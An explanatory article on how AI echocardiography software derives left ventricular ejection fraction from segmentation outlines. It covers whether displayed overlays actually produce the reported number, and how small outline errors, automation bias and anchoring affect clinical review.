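# Segmentation overlays as a check on AI measurements in medical imaging

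## What is a segmentation overlay, and how does a heart measurement come from it?

A segmentation overlay is a coloured region or line that software draws on top of a medical image to mark an organ, a chamber or a tumour. Segmentation is the step that identifies which pixels belong to the structure. The boundary of the resulting region is the outline, which most of the literature calls a "contour". Many medical AI systems segment a structure to measure it. For instance, once the software has labelled the pixels that belong to the heart's main pumping chamber, it can calculate how much blood the chamber holds. The overlay lets a clinician compare the outline with the image underneath and judge whether to trust the measurement.

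The technique is also common well beyond the heart. *ESR Essentials* (Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), a set of European recommendations for radiologists, lists among its uses measuring tumour growth, measuring muscle or visceral fat, and planning operations. Radiotherapy departments have long drawn outlines by hand around the tumours they want to irradiate and the organs they want to spare. In pregnancy scans, the software in *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) fits an ellipse to the segmented fetal skull, calculates the head's circumference from the ellipse, and uses the circumference to estimate how far along the pregnancy is. Heart ultrasound is a good main example because the calculation from outline to measurement is short and standard, and a lot depends on the measurement.

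### The left ventricle on ultrasound

An echocardiogram is an ultrasound exam of the heart. A sonographer holds a probe against the patient's chest, records short videos of the beating heart from several standard positions, and takes measurements from them. A cardiologist then interprets the videos and measurements. In *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, Heo, Lee and Chang (2026) call echocardiography the most widely used kind of heart imaging, valued because it is portable and safe and shows the heart moving in real time.

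The left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood out to the body, is roughly bullet-shaped. Its tip is called the apex, and blood enters from the left atrium through the mitral valve at its base. To measure the ventricle, the sonographer places the probe near the apex and images the heart lengthwise. This gives the apical four-chamber view, which shows both ventricles and both atria. Rotating the probe gives the apical two-chamber view, which shows only the left ventricle and left atrium. Both views are flat slices through the same three-dimensional chamber, and the average angle between them is about 53 degrees, according to the joint American and European guideline, *Recommendations for Cardiac Chamber Quantification by Echocardiography in Adults* (Lang, Badano and colleagues, 2015).

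Left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF) is the share of the blood in the ventricle that one beat expels. It compares the volume at end-diastole, when the ventricle is fullest, with the volume at end-systole, when it is emptiest:

LVEF = (EDV − ESV) / EDV

Here EDV is the end-diastolic volume and ESV is the end-systolic volume. In the data Lang and colleagues pooled from healthy men, the average EDV was 106 mL and the average ESV was 41 mL, which gives an LVEF of about 61%. The guideline treats 52–72% as normal for men and 54–74% as normal for women. Below those ranges, it classes an LVEF down to 41% as mildly abnormal, 30–40% as moderately abnormal, and under 30% as severely abnormal.

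Doctors use cut-offs on this scale to choose treatments. One cut-off is for the implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, a small device that monitors the heart rhythm and delivers electrical pulses to correct dangerous abnormalities. The current criterion for heart failure patients is an LVEF of 35% or less despite optimised medication (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). The same source reports on CMR GUIDE, a trial that tested the device in 353 patients with scarred hearts and an LVEF of 36–50% and found no significant difference in its main outcome. *Cardiac rhythm devices in heart failure with reduced ejection fraction* (Bozkurt, 2025) gives a second cut-off, an LVEF of 40% or less, which defines the type of heart failure for which guidelines strongly recommend a combination of four drugs.

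The cut-offs change. In July 2026, *Global HF consensus overhauls LVEF-based classification* (Wellbelove, 2026) reported that an international consensus was abandoning "arbitrary" LVEF values as the basis for classifying heart failure. The following month, new guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (2026) dropped the separate category for 41–49% and set a single cut-off at 50%. Particular treatments still depend on particular values, however, and decision thresholds are usually about ten points apart, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Continuous Quantification of Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction* (Dembi, Patankar and colleagues, 2026). Repeat manual measurements by experienced readers typically agree only to within about ten points either way, a margin of error close to the gap between thresholds.

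A small difference in volume can move a patient across a clinical threshold. A ventricle that holds 120 mL when full and 72 mL when emptiest has an LVEF of 40%. If the second volume were 78 mL, a difference of little more than a teaspoon, the LVEF would be 35%.

### Choosing the view and the frames

To measure LVEF by hand, a sonographer finds the two apical views, picks the frames in each where the ventricle is fullest and emptiest, and traces the inside of the ventricle on those four frames. Dembi and colleagues divide automated methods into those that copy this workflow and those that predict LVEF directly from the images, without calculating it from an outline. An overlay is a natural display for methods that copy the workflow, in which errors at one step carry into the next.

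The first step is to find the right view, because a full study contains more than a dozen standard views and the rules for measuring a ventricle apply to only a few of them. Skoczylas, Deleska and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Echocardiographic Workflow*, describe a neural network that recognised 15 views with 97.8% accuracy on video clips. Some products automate this step only partly. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology in Cardiovascular Imaging*, the operator picks one apical image and the software retrieves the best-matching recording from the stored study.

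The next step is to choose the two frames. Lang and colleagues define end-diastole as the first frame after the mitral valve closes, or the frame in which the ventricle is largest. End-systole is the frame after the aortic valve closes, or the one in which the ventricle is smallest. Many systems use a separate network to find these frames. The software in *Self-supervised learning for label-free segmentation in cardiac ultrasound* instead segments the chamber in every frame first, plots the area over time, and takes the frame with the largest area as end-diastole and the one with the smallest as end-systole. With that design, a segmentation error can lead to the wrong choice of frame as well as the wrong volume.

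Some systems also include a quality check that rejects unusable recordings before measuring anything. Skoczylas and colleagues consider this essential, since a measurement from a poor image can be worse than none. Recordings can also fail later, during segmentation. In *Generative augmentations for improved cardiac ultrasound segmentation using diffusion models*, Van De Vyver, Lenz and colleagues (2025) ran an automated chain on 1,900 examinations and omitted those in which segmentation failed for every heartbeat. They could compare LVEF values in 1,872. Most of the failures involved poor images or the wrong view.

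### From pixels to a mask

The third step, segmentation, produces what the clinician will see. To a computer, an ultrasound frame is a grid of brightness values. The network gives every pixel in this grid a score for each possible label, and the software keeps the label with the highest score. *The impact of heart rate on echocardiographic measures of left ventricular function* describes a system with four labels: heart muscle, left atrium, lumen (the blood-filled cavity) and background. The pixels that share a label form a mask, a map the same size as the image with the structure filled in.

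Most such networks are variants of a design called U-Net. The first half shrinks the image into a coarse summary of what lies where. The second half expands that summary back to full size, while "skip connections" carry fine detail from the first half so that features such as thin walls are not lost. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's settings to reduce the mismatch between its masks and those that experts drew by hand on the same images. CAMUS, a widely used public collection, holds 2,000 labelled images from 500 patients.

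Software turns the mask into an outline by following the edge of the labelled region. *Ejection Fraction Estimation from Echocardiograms Using Optimal Left Ventricle Feature Extraction*, for example, derives contour points from the mask and takes its measurements from those points. A mask can contain holes or stray patches of pixels separate from the main region. Chupetlovska and colleagues describe a standard clean-up that groups connected pixels and deletes groups below a certain size.

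Developers usually grade a mask with the Dice coefficient, a score from 0 to 1 for how much two regions overlap. It is twice the area the regions share, divided by the sum of their areas. If a program marks 10,000 pixels as ventricle, a cardiologist marks 9,000, and 8,550 pixels are in both regions, the Dice coefficient is 17,100 / 19,000, or 0.90. A related score, surface Dice, measures how much of the two boundaries lies within a chosen distance of each other.

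A Dice coefficient depends heavily on whose tracing serves as the reference. Van De Vyver and colleagues trained a standard segmentation network on Norwegian recordings and got a Dice coefficient of 0.95 for the ventricle on other recordings from the same collection. On CAMUS, the same network scored 0.80. The score was markedly worse on deeper scans, and adding artificially varied images to the training set raised the CAMUS score to 0.89, so some of the drop came from images unlike those in training. The two groups of experts had also followed different conventions for drawing the borders, so even a network that reproduced one group's style perfectly would score lower against the other's tracings. Clinicians can't calculate a Dice coefficient at the bedside because they have no reference tracing.

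### From outline to volume

An outline is flat and a ventricle is not. The standard bridge between them is the biplane method of discs, also called the modified Simpson's rule, which Lang and colleagues recommend for two-dimensional ultrasound. It treats the ventricle as a stack of 20 thin discs, from the mitral valve to the apex. Each disc is an ellipse, with one diameter read from the four-chamber outline and the other from the two-chamber outline:

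V = (π/4) Σ aᵢbᵢ (L/20), summed over the discs i = 1 to 20

V is the volume of the ventricle, aᵢ is the width of the outline at disc i in the four-chamber view, and bᵢ is the width at the same level in the two-chamber view. L is the length of the ventricle, so L/20 is the thickness of one disc. The factor π/4 appears because an ellipse with diameters a and b has the area πab/4. In a ventricle 8.8 cm long, each disc is 0.44 cm thick, and a disc that measures 4.6 cm in one view and 4.4 cm in the other holds about 7 mL. Adding the volumes of all 20 discs gives V. The software calculates V once from the end-diastolic outlines and once from the end-systolic ones, then uses the two volumes in the LVEF formula.

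Everything in the formula except the constants comes from the outlines and the scale of the image, so the rules for drawing the outlines matter. The American Society of Echocardiography (2018), in a quick guide for laboratories, instructs staff to trace the border between the blood and the compact heart muscle and to leave out the papillary muscles, which project into the cavity. Staff draw a straight line across the open end at the mitral valve. The length L runs from the middle of that line to the farthest point of the outline. Lang and colleagues advise measuring L in both views and using the longer one. *How can common errors in left heart echocardiography be avoided?*, a German expert proposal, allows the two lengths to differ by no more than 10%.

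The method also assumes that every cross-section of the ventricle is an ellipse, that the two views cut it along its long and short diameters, and that the base is perpendicular to the long axis. When these assumptions are wrong, even a perfect tracing can give the wrong volume. Kim, Beqiri and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Simpson's Rule*, measured this error using three-dimensional models of the ventricle built from magnetic resonance scans. They extracted the two apical views from each model by computer and applied the formula, so the outlines were exact and the true volumes were known. In the largest group, of about 4,100 adults, the formula still underestimated volume by 2.2% on average. That error is small for a typical heart, but the method did worst in the group with heart failure, whose measurements matter most.

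Software sometimes modifies the textbook formula. When only the four-chamber view is available, a program can use that view's width for both diameters. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* describes adding up the discs for each view separately and then averaging the two volumes. This replaces the product ab with the average of a² and b², which is larger whenever the two widths differ. For a disc measuring 5.5 cm by 4 cm, the average is 5% larger. Kim and colleagues add that commercial packages modify the formula in ways the literature does not detail. Identical outlines can therefore yield slightly different volumes in different products.

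### What the clinician can do with the outline

The software can then draw the outline over the frame it came from and print the volumes and LVEF beside it. The clinician can accept the result, drag part of the border to correct it and have the software recalculate, or reject it and trace the ventricle by hand. Heo and colleagues use the term "human-in-the-loop" for workflows in which clinicians explicitly verify, modify or approve AI output before it enters the final report. In the semi-automated three-dimensional programs that the American Society of Echocardiography describes, the program computes a volume only after the operator has reviewed and approved the borders.

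Whether anyone can edit an overlay later depends partly on the file format. Chupetlovska and colleagues recommend DICOM SEG, a format that is part of the general standard for medical images. It stores a label for every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel), stays linked to the original scan and can be edited. If the overlay is saved in the alternative format, called a secondary capture, a colleague who disagrees with the outline cannot correct it.

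### The case for showing the outline

Supporters of overlays argue that an LVEF of 38% on its own gives a cardiologist nothing to inspect. She can compare it with her impression of the beating heart, but if the two disagree, she can't tell why. An outline shows where the model placed the wall, the valve and the end of the cavity, so anyone trained to trace ventricles can check it against the image without knowing anything about neural networks. If the line cuts through the middle of the cavity or spills into the atrium, she can see the mistake and roughly how large it is, then fix that stretch of border without discarding the rest.

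Heo and colleagues make this argument about echocardiography. They write that when a model predicts a diagnosis directly from the video, without traceable contours, clinicians have "no mechanism to visually verify the output". They distinguish explaining a result afterwards, for instance with a map of the image regions that most influenced the model, from giving the reader something to verify, such as chamber outlines, the choice of view, or explicit warnings of failure. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on how clinicians work rather than on a trial showing that readers with overlays catch more wrong measurements than readers without them.

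The argument also requires that the displayed outline is the one that produced the number, that an error large enough to matter looks wrong, and that the person at the screen examines the outline and acts on what she sees. Two well-known habits of mind can affect whether she does.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of using one's own judgement. For example, a cardiologist near the end of a long list might open a study in which the software has drawn a smooth outline and reported an LVEF of 52%. The outline stops well short of the apex. She would not have drawn it that way, but it looks finished, and she signs the report. Heo and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest where readers get through many studies quickly, and Chupetlovska and colleagues think inexperienced readers are especially prone to it.

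Anchoring, the pull of a first value or outline on the final one, is subtler because the reviewer does make corrections. Suppose the software's outline gives an LVEF of 46%, but a cardiologist tracing the same frames from scratch would get 38%. Starting from the software's outline, he notices that the border is wrong along one wall, moves it part of the way, and stops at 43% because the line now looks reasonable. The outline is recorded as reviewed and edited by an expert, but most of the original error remains in the measurement.

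## Is the number on the screen computed from the outline on the screen?

The case for overlays assumes that the software computed the number from the outline displayed beside it, but some systems do not work this way. An overlay is faithful if it shows what the software used to reach its result. An outline can follow the edge of the ventricle perfectly and still be unfaithful if a different network predicted the LVEF without using it. The clinician sees the same display either way.

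Automated LVEF systems follow one of three broad designs:

1. *Calculation from the outline.* The software segments the ventricle, then calculates the volumes and LVEF from the outlines.
2. *Direct regression alone.* A network takes in an image or video and outputs an LVEF. It draws no outline.
3. *Direct regression with a separate outline.* One network predicts LVEF from the video, another network draws the outline, and the software displays both.

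Calculation is the most common design in research, but direct regression is not rare. Of the 79 studies in Dembi and colleagues' review that tested newly developed models, 49 calculated LVEF from a segmentation or similar measurements and 28 used direct regression. The median error was 5.1 percentage points for calculation and 4.4 for direct regression. This suggests that models lose little accuracy by estimating LVEF without an outline. It doesn't establish that direct regression is better, because most of its results came from internal tests on public datasets, and models usually do worse on data from elsewhere. The review has no separate category for systems that use direct regression but also display an outline.

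### When the outline does produce the number

Even software that calculates LVEF from outlines may use more outlines than the two on the screen. *Development of Automated Neural Network Prediction for Echocardiographic Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that segments the ventricle in every frame of a four-chamber video. It calculates volume with the area–length method, a simpler alternative to the method of discs. The volume is proportional to A²/L, where A is the area inside the outline and L is the length of the ventricle.

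The software gets A by counting pixels in the mask. It uses a group of regression models to predict L from the mask's area, width and height, rather than measuring L on the outline. To dampen segmentation errors, it averages the end-diastolic area with the largest 10% of areas in the whole video and the largest 10% in the same heartbeat. It treats end-systole in a similar way, then averages LVEF over all the beats.

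A cardiologist who corrected a single outline might therefore barely change the LVEF, because that outline is only one of many inputs. But if the outlines are wrong throughout the video, the LVEF will probably be wrong too, and someone who plays the video with the overlay on might see why.

### EchoNet-Dynamic

EchoNet-Dynamic is an influential early example of direct regression with a separate outline. Ouyang, He and colleagues developed it at Stanford with 10,030 four-chamber videos, each from a different patient, and described it in *Video-based AI for beat-to-beat assessment of cardiac function* (2020). Newer models have overtaken it, but researchers still use its public dataset, and a randomized trial compared it with sonographers.

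The segmentation network uses DeepLabv3, a design whose filters sample pixels at spaced intervals to pick up larger patterns. Sonographers and cardiologists traced the ventricle in only two frames of each video, at end-diastole and end-systole. The network learned from these tracings to segment every frame. On test videos, its Dice coefficient against the human tracings was 0.93 at end-diastole and 0.90 at end-systole.

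The video network never receives those outlines. Its input is a clip of 32 frames, made from every other frame of the original video. Each of its processing blocks detects patterns within a frame and then changes from one frame to the next. Training adjusted the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and the LVEF that clinicians had recorded. Nothing in this procedure requires the network to locate the border of the ventricle or estimate a volume. Clinicians had calculated the recorded values with the biplane method, as Zhang and colleagues note, so the network learned to reproduce from one view a number that clinicians had calculated from two.

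The outlines only help to decide which frames the video network sees, and the network makes its prediction without them. The software plots the segmented area over time and treats each low point as a contraction. It cuts a clip around each contraction, the video network predicts an LVEF for each clip, and the software reports the average. Using the outlines this way did little for accuracy. *Interpretable AI for beat-to-beat cardiac function assessment* (Ouyang, He and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports an average error of 4.2 points for single clips and 4.1 points with beat-by-beat averaging.

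The earlier version's introduction also described the segmentations as part of the video network's input, while its methods section described only their use in finding heartbeats. The 2020 paper omits the first description and describes a network that predicts LVEF from the "native" videos. If the outlines had been an input, correcting one could have changed the LVEF, but not by an amount a cardiologist could calculate from a formula.

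Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless call the segmentation "a clinician-interpretable intermediary that mimics the clinical workflow", and write that it helps clinicians "better understand how it makes predictions". This is a fair description of how the system finds heartbeats. It is misleading about how the system arrives at an LVEF of 38% rather than 48%, because clinicians calculate LVEF from the volumes they trace and the system does not.

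Specialists can get this wrong too. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Echocardiography for Systolic Function Assessment*, a review, describes EchoNet-Dynamic's segmentation model as drawing a curve of the ventricle's volume to evaluate LVEF, which would mean that LVEF is calculated from the outline. A clinician who sees only the finished display has even less information about how the number was computed.

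A later system for the right ventricle, EchoNet-RV, pairs the same two kinds of network. It estimates fractional area change, the percentage by which the chamber's area shrinks during a beat. Software could calculate this from the areas inside two outlines with one subtraction and one division. The abstract of *Artificial intelligence-enabled echocardiographic assessment of right ventricular function* describes the outputs of the two networks only as "combined", so a clinician reading it cannot tell whether the outline determines the measurement.

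### LVEF with no outline

PanEcho, a newer system from Yale and the University of Texas at Austin, uses direct regression alone (Holste, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024). It performs 39 tasks, from detecting valve disease to estimating LVEF. An image encoder summarises each video frame as a list of numbers. A transformer, a kind of network that relates the items in a sequence to one another, combines these lists into a summary of the whole clip. "Output heads", small networks that each handle one task, then turn that summary into a diagnosis or a measurement. The average LVEF error was 4.2 points on later examinations from Yale and 4.5 on examinations from a heart centre in Budapest.

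PanEcho, the model described in *Complete AI-Enabled Echocardiography Interpretation with Multitask Deep Learning* (Holste, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2025), does not use a mask at any stage. The code released with the final paper takes in a clip and returns probabilities for the diagnoses and "direct estimates" for the measurements. PanEcho also estimates ventricular volumes, but with separate output heads, so its LVEF may not match the value calculated from those volumes.

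PanEcho also averages its predictions over all the usable videos in an examination, including views in which nobody would trace the ventricle to measure its volume. Holste and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be harder to interpret without a segmentation step, and suggest that future versions could add a segmentation overlay on some views "for improved transparency". Unless they also changed how PanEcho estimates LVEF, the display would look more transparent, but the LVEF would still be computed separately from the outline.

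Mayo Clinic's *How artificial intelligence (AI) helps determine ejection fraction from a single frame* (2026) describes a model that goes further, estimating LVEF from one still frame instead of video of the heartbeat. It is less accurate than models that use video, but it performed well in groups of patients from several sites, particularly when researchers averaged its estimates from one frame in each of several clips.

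A single frame shows the ventricle at one moment, so even a perfect outline would supply only one of the two volumes needed to calculate LVEF. The model presumably relies on features that tend to accompany a low LVEF, such as an enlarged chamber. Mayo Clinic's researchers suggest that some of these features may be too subtle for people to see. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced the model tended to peak in the left ventricle. An outline of the ventricle on such an image would show that the software could find the chamber, but the estimate could not have been calculated from a pair of outlines.

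None of this makes direct regression a bad way to estimate LVEF. Experienced cardiologists often estimate it by eye, without tracing anything. But a cardiologist who doubts a colleague's visual estimate looks at the video again or measures the ventricle herself, rather than judging the estimate by how good someone else's outline looks.

### What a reviewer can conclude from the outline

Suppose the display shows an LVEF of 50%, but the patient's true value is 40%. In a system that calculates LVEF from the outlines, the error might come from an end-systolic outline drawn too small. Say the software measured an end-diastolic volume of 120 mL and an end-systolic volume of 60 mL, when the end-systolic volume should have been 72 mL. A cardiologist who sees that the end-systolic outline cuts through the cavity can drag it outward. The end-systolic volume rises to 72 mL, and the software recalculates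 the LVEF as 40%.

Now suppose a video network predicted the 50% and a separate network drew the outline. The outline may be excellent, with volumes of 120 mL and 72 mL, which give an LVEF of 40%. The cardiologist inspects it, finds nothing to correct and accepts an LVEF that is ten points too high. Her careful check of the outline didn't test the number, because the number wasn't computed from it. She might have been more suspicious of the 50% if it had appeared without an outline.

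The opposite mistake is also possible. The video network might correctly predict an LVEF of 40% while the segmentation network draws an outline that spills into the atrium. A cardiologist who assumes the number came from the outline would reject a good measurement. If she corrects the outline instead, the displayed LVEF may not change, or the software may replace it with a value calculated from her edited tracing, which could be better or worse than the original.

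### Could disagreement serve as a warning?

Separate outlines could be a useful check if the software calculated a second LVEF from them and compared it with the prediction. If the video network predicts 55% and the outlines imply 35%, at least one of them is wrong, and the cardiologist should measure the ventricle herself. The software has to calculate and display the second number because few people could look at two outlines and tell an LVEF of 50% from one of 40%.

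How well the warning works depends on the size of the errors and on whether the two methods tend to make them at the same time. Root mean squared error measures typical error, with extra weight given to large errors, and its median in Dembi and colleagues' review was 6.5 points. Suppose both methods have errors of that size, with no overall bias and a bell-shaped distribution, and the software warns the user whenever the two values differ by more than ten points.

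| If the two methods' errors are | Share of all patients who trigger a warning | Share of predictions ten points off that trigger one |
|---|---|---|
| unrelated | about 28% | about 50% |
| moderately related (correlation 0.5) | about 12% | about 19% |

The bottom row is probably closer to reality. Both networks analyse the same recording, and in EchoNet-Dynamic both learned from the same hospital's videos and measurements. If the probe was at a bad angle or the wall was hard to see, both could be wrong in the same direction and still agree. The cardiologist would then take their agreement as reassurance when she needs a warning. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but more missed errors.

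A warning also doesn't show which value is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues took 40 videos in which EchoNet-Dynamic differed most from the original human measurement, by 15 points on average. Five experts compared the two values for each video without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's value in 17 cases and the human one in 23. They noted considerable problems with image quality or acquisition in 15 videos. Large disagreements did identify recordings that needed human review.

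More recent evidence suggests caution about how much a segmentation network can reveal about another network's mistakes. In *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026) trained models to predict when EchoNet-Dynamic and PanEcho would be wrong, so that software could withhold the riskiest estimates. They gave these models the internal features of various networks, which are the numerical summaries of a video that a network computes before it produces its output.

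Without any withholding, EchoNet-Dynamic's average error on the test examinations was 6.1 points. When the researchers used features from the segmentation network to decide what to withhold, the error averaged over different amounts of withholding was 6.3 points. With features from EchoNet-Dynamic's video network, it fell to 5.0. PanEcho's error also fell with features from EchoNet-Dynamic's video network, but not with those from the segmentation network.

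Kabra and colleagues did not test the warning directly, because they did not compare the predictions with LVEF values calculated from outlines. In another analysis, the segmentation features helped to identify groups of videos with unusually large errors. Comparing the two LVEF values might still work, but a developer would need to show how many wrong predictions it catches and how many false alarms it causes.

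### What manufacturers would have to disclose

A clinician can't tell from the display which design the software uses, so the manufacturer has to explain it. Most importantly, the manufacturer should disclose whether the software calculates the reported LVEF from the displayed outlines. If it does, the clinician also needs to know which formula and views it uses, whether it averages over other frames or beats, and whether another model supplies any inputs, such as ventricular length. If a separate network draws the outline, the display should make that clear beside the number. In either case, the manufacturer should explain what happens to the LVEF when someone edits the outline.

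A user can partly test whether the LVEF is computed from the outline by moving the border slightly. If the LVEF stays the same even after larger edits, it probably isn't computed from the outline. If a one-pixel change makes the LVEF jump from 50% to 41%, the software has probably switched from a predicted value to one calculated from the outline. A small, proportionate change is consistent with the original number having come from the outline, but does not prove it.

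Regulatory clearance does not establish whether a product computes its number from the displayed outline. According to the review *AI in Echocardiography*, companies including TOMTEC and Ultromics have clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration for software that measures LVEF automatically. Clearance for "automated ejection fraction" describes a function that any of the three designs could perform. It is unclear whether the clearance documents for current products disclose the design, and hospitals would have to check each product.

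The answer is hard to find in the research literature. Heo and colleagues note that commercial platforms increasingly rely on proprietary algorithms with limited interpretability. Dembi and colleagues sort newly developed models by design but put all 29 studies of ready-made commercial products in a single group. A hospital that wants to use the overlay as a check should therefore ask the manufacturer, in writing, whether the software computes the number on the screen from the outline shown beside it.

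## Which outline errors change the measurement, and which can a viewer see?

Software that measures LVEF tends to be accurate on average but can be far off for an individual patient. An October 2026 review by Dembi and colleagues collected 108 studies that compared automated LVEF with a reference measurement, usually made by people using ultrasound. The median bias, or how far a method's values were too high or too low on average, was 1.5 percentage points. The median of the mean absolute errors, which ignore direction, was 4.9 points. The limits of agreement, the range that contains about 95% of the individual differences, had a median width of 26 points.

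In a typical study, the limits of agreement ran from about 13 points below the reference to 13 points above it. An automated LVEF of 45% is therefore compatible with a reference value anywhere from about 32% (moderately abnormal) to 58% (normal). Only 10 of the 66 studies with such limits had them within ten points either way, which is roughly what experienced readers achieve when they repeat a measurement. The median width of the limits was also 26 points for newly developed models that calculate LVEF from outlines.

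Bad outlines account for only part of this spread. Some of the differences come from the human reference, the recording, or real changes in the heart between examinations, and the review could not separate these causes. However, many studies calculated agreement only for examinations that the software could analyse, so it may perform worse in routine use.

### What a two-millimetre error does to LVEF

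A simplified ventricle shows how small an outline error can be and still matter. Treat the chamber as an ellipsoid, a shape like a rugby ball, with length L and width D. Its volume is:

V = (π/6)LD²

Suppose L is 9.0 cm and D is 5.0 cm at end-diastole, and L is 7.5 cm and D is 3.9 cm at end-systole. The LVEF is then 49%. The table shows the result if the software draws both side walls slightly too far in or out but gets the length right.

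| Error on each side wall | End-diastolic volume | End-systolic volume | LVEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 mL | 60 mL | 49% |
| 1 mm inward at end-systole only | 118 mL | 54 mL | 54% |
| 2 mm inward at end-systole only | 118 mL | 48 mL | 59% |
| 2 mm outward at end-systole only | 118 mL | 73 mL | 38% |
| 2 mm inward in both frames | 100 mL | 48 mL | 52% |

A 2 mm error in one frame changes the LVEF by about ten points, the usual distance between decision thresholds. The volume formula squares the width, so moving both walls in by 2 mm at end-systole removes about 10% of the width but 19% of the volume. The flat outline on the screen loses only 10% of its area, and its Dice coefficient against the correct outline is still about 0.95, as high as Van De Vyver and colleagues' network scored on recordings from its own collection.

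When both frames have the same 2 mm error, the LVEF rises only to 52% because the two errors largely cancel. The volumes are still wrong, by 15% at end-diastole and 19% at end-systole, and would mislead a cardiologist who wants to know whether the ventricle is enlarged.

Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues (2026), in *The segmentation ceiling*, derived a formula for this effect, which holds approximately when the errors are small:

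error in LVEF ≈ (1 − LVEF) × (e_D − e_S)

Here e_D and e_S are the percentage errors in the end-diastolic and end-systolic volumes. If both volumes are 10% too small, the second bracket is zero and the LVEF does not change. If the end-diastolic volume is 5% too small and the end-systolic volume is 5% too large, the errors add together, and an LVEF of 49% falls by about five percentage points.

A given percentage error in a volume changes the LVEF more in a weak heart, because the error is multiplied by (1 − LVEF). A 10% error in the end-systolic volume alone changes the LVEF by four points if the true value is 60%, but by seven points if it is 30%. Weak ventricles are often enlarged, so a 1 mm error is a smaller share of their width, but it can still matter. For example, a ventricle that measures 10.0 by 6.5 cm at end-diastole and 9.3 by 5.5 cm at end-systole has an LVEF of 33%. Drawing each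 side wall 1 mm too far in at end-systole raises the LVEF to 38%, and the patient no longer appears to meet the 35% criterion for an implantable defibrillator.

### Do the errors cancel in practice?

Outline errors at end-diastole and end-systole partly cancel when LVEF is calculated. Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues tested a segmentation network with the same design as EchoNet-Dynamic's and a Dice coefficient of about 0.92, comparing the area inside its outlines with the area inside expert tracings. The area errors had a standard deviation of 13.8%. Errors in the two frames had a correlation of 0.52, so an outline that was too small in one frame was often too small in the other. At an LVEF of 60%, this works out to a typical LVEF error of 5.4 points, compared with about 7.8 points if errors of the same size were unrelated.

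Even 5.4 points may be too low, because the calculation equates percentage error in area with percentage error in volume. In the ellipsoid example, a 10% loss of area reduced the volume by 19%.

Clinical studies also fit the idea that LVEF is less sensitive than volume to consistent errors. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* (Campbell, Petrie and colleagues, 2025) examined 867 people in Glasgow with suspected heart failure. The study classed the software as interchangeable with human readers if it disagreed with two readers not much more than they disagreed with each other. On scans from a handheld device, LVEF met this standard but the end-diastolic and end-systolic volumes did not.

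*Real-time deep learning-based image guiding and automated left ventricular measurements* (Pettersen, Sabo and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary scanning and manual tracing with automated guidance and automated measurement used together. Several operators scanned the same 47 patients in turn. The automated combination reduced the variation between two operators' end-diastolic volumes from 15% to 6%, but the variation in LVEF hardly changed (9% against 8%). One likely reason is that a person who traces generously does so in both frames, so some of the error already cancelled out in manual LVEF.

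When the AI underestimates one volume and overestimates the other, both errors push LVEF in the same direction. In 144 heart MRI examinations described in *A semi-automated quality assurance tool for cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging* (2025), the AI's end-diastolic volume was on average 2.1 mL lower than the expert's and its end-systolic volume 3.1 mL higher. Nobody could see differences that small on an overlay, yet the AI's LVEF was on average 3.0 points too low.

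A reviewer therefore learns more from the two frames side by side than from either one alone, because the LVEF depends on whether the outline sits in the same place relative to the wall in both. If the outline follows the inner edge of the muscle at end-diastole but runs slightly inside the cavity at end-systole, the LVEF will be too high, although each outline might look acceptable separately.

### Errors that a viewer can see

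Leakage, where the marked region spills out of the ventricle into the atrium or the heart muscle, is among the easiest errors to recognise. In the first example above, a leak 1 cm deep and 3 cm wide into the left atrium adds about 7 mL. This lowers the LVEF from 49% to 43% if it happens at end-systole, or raises it to 52% if it happens at end-diastole. Anyone who can find the mitral valve can see that part of the coloured region is on the wrong side of it. An outline around the wrong chamber is even easier to recognise.

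A viewer can also see a missed apex, because dark cavity remains beyond the end of the outline, but the error can affect the measurement less than its appearance suggests. If the end-systolic outline in the example stops 1.5 cm short of the apex, it leaves out only about 10% of the volume, because the chamber is narrow there, and the LVEF rises to 55%. Drawing the side walls 1 mm too far in changes the LVEF by about the same amount, and drawing them 2 mm too far in changes it roughly twice as much. A real apex may be blunter than an ellipsoid's, and missing it would then change the LVEF more.

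The Dice coefficient ranks these errors in the wrong order. It is about 0.92 for the outline that misses the apex and 0.95 for the one with the 2 mm error, although the 2 mm error distorts the LVEF twice as much. Comparisons of whole models have shown a milder mismatch. In *Evaluating self-supervised echocardiographic representations across downstream extraction strategies for left-ventricular segmentation* (2026), better overlap generally went with more accurate LVEF, but the segmentation model with the highest Dice coefficient did not have the smallest LVEF error. The paper suggests that small border differences or small leaks can alter the volumes while barely affecting the Dice coefficient.

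A score based on what an expert notices might seem a better guide. McCague, Buddenkotte and colleagues, in *AUGMENT* (2024), built one around four categories of error:

- *Quantity:* the number of separate regions is wrong. For a ventricle, this could mean a stray patch of pixels in the atrium.
- *Area:* the region is too large or too small.
- *Contour:* the boundary is in the wrong place or has the wrong shape.
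- *Content:* the region includes tissue that does not belong to the structure, or omits tissue that does.

An expert gives each outline a score from 0 to 7, where 7 means no errors. McCague and colleagues tried this scoring system on CT scans of ovarian cancer, which is difficult to segment. One experienced radiologist scored outlines of 27 scans without knowing who or what had drawn them. The AI's outlines scored about as well as those of trainee radiologists, although its Dice coefficients averaged only 0.72 and 0.64 for the two disease sites. Outlines that trainees produced by correcting the AI's work scored higher than either.

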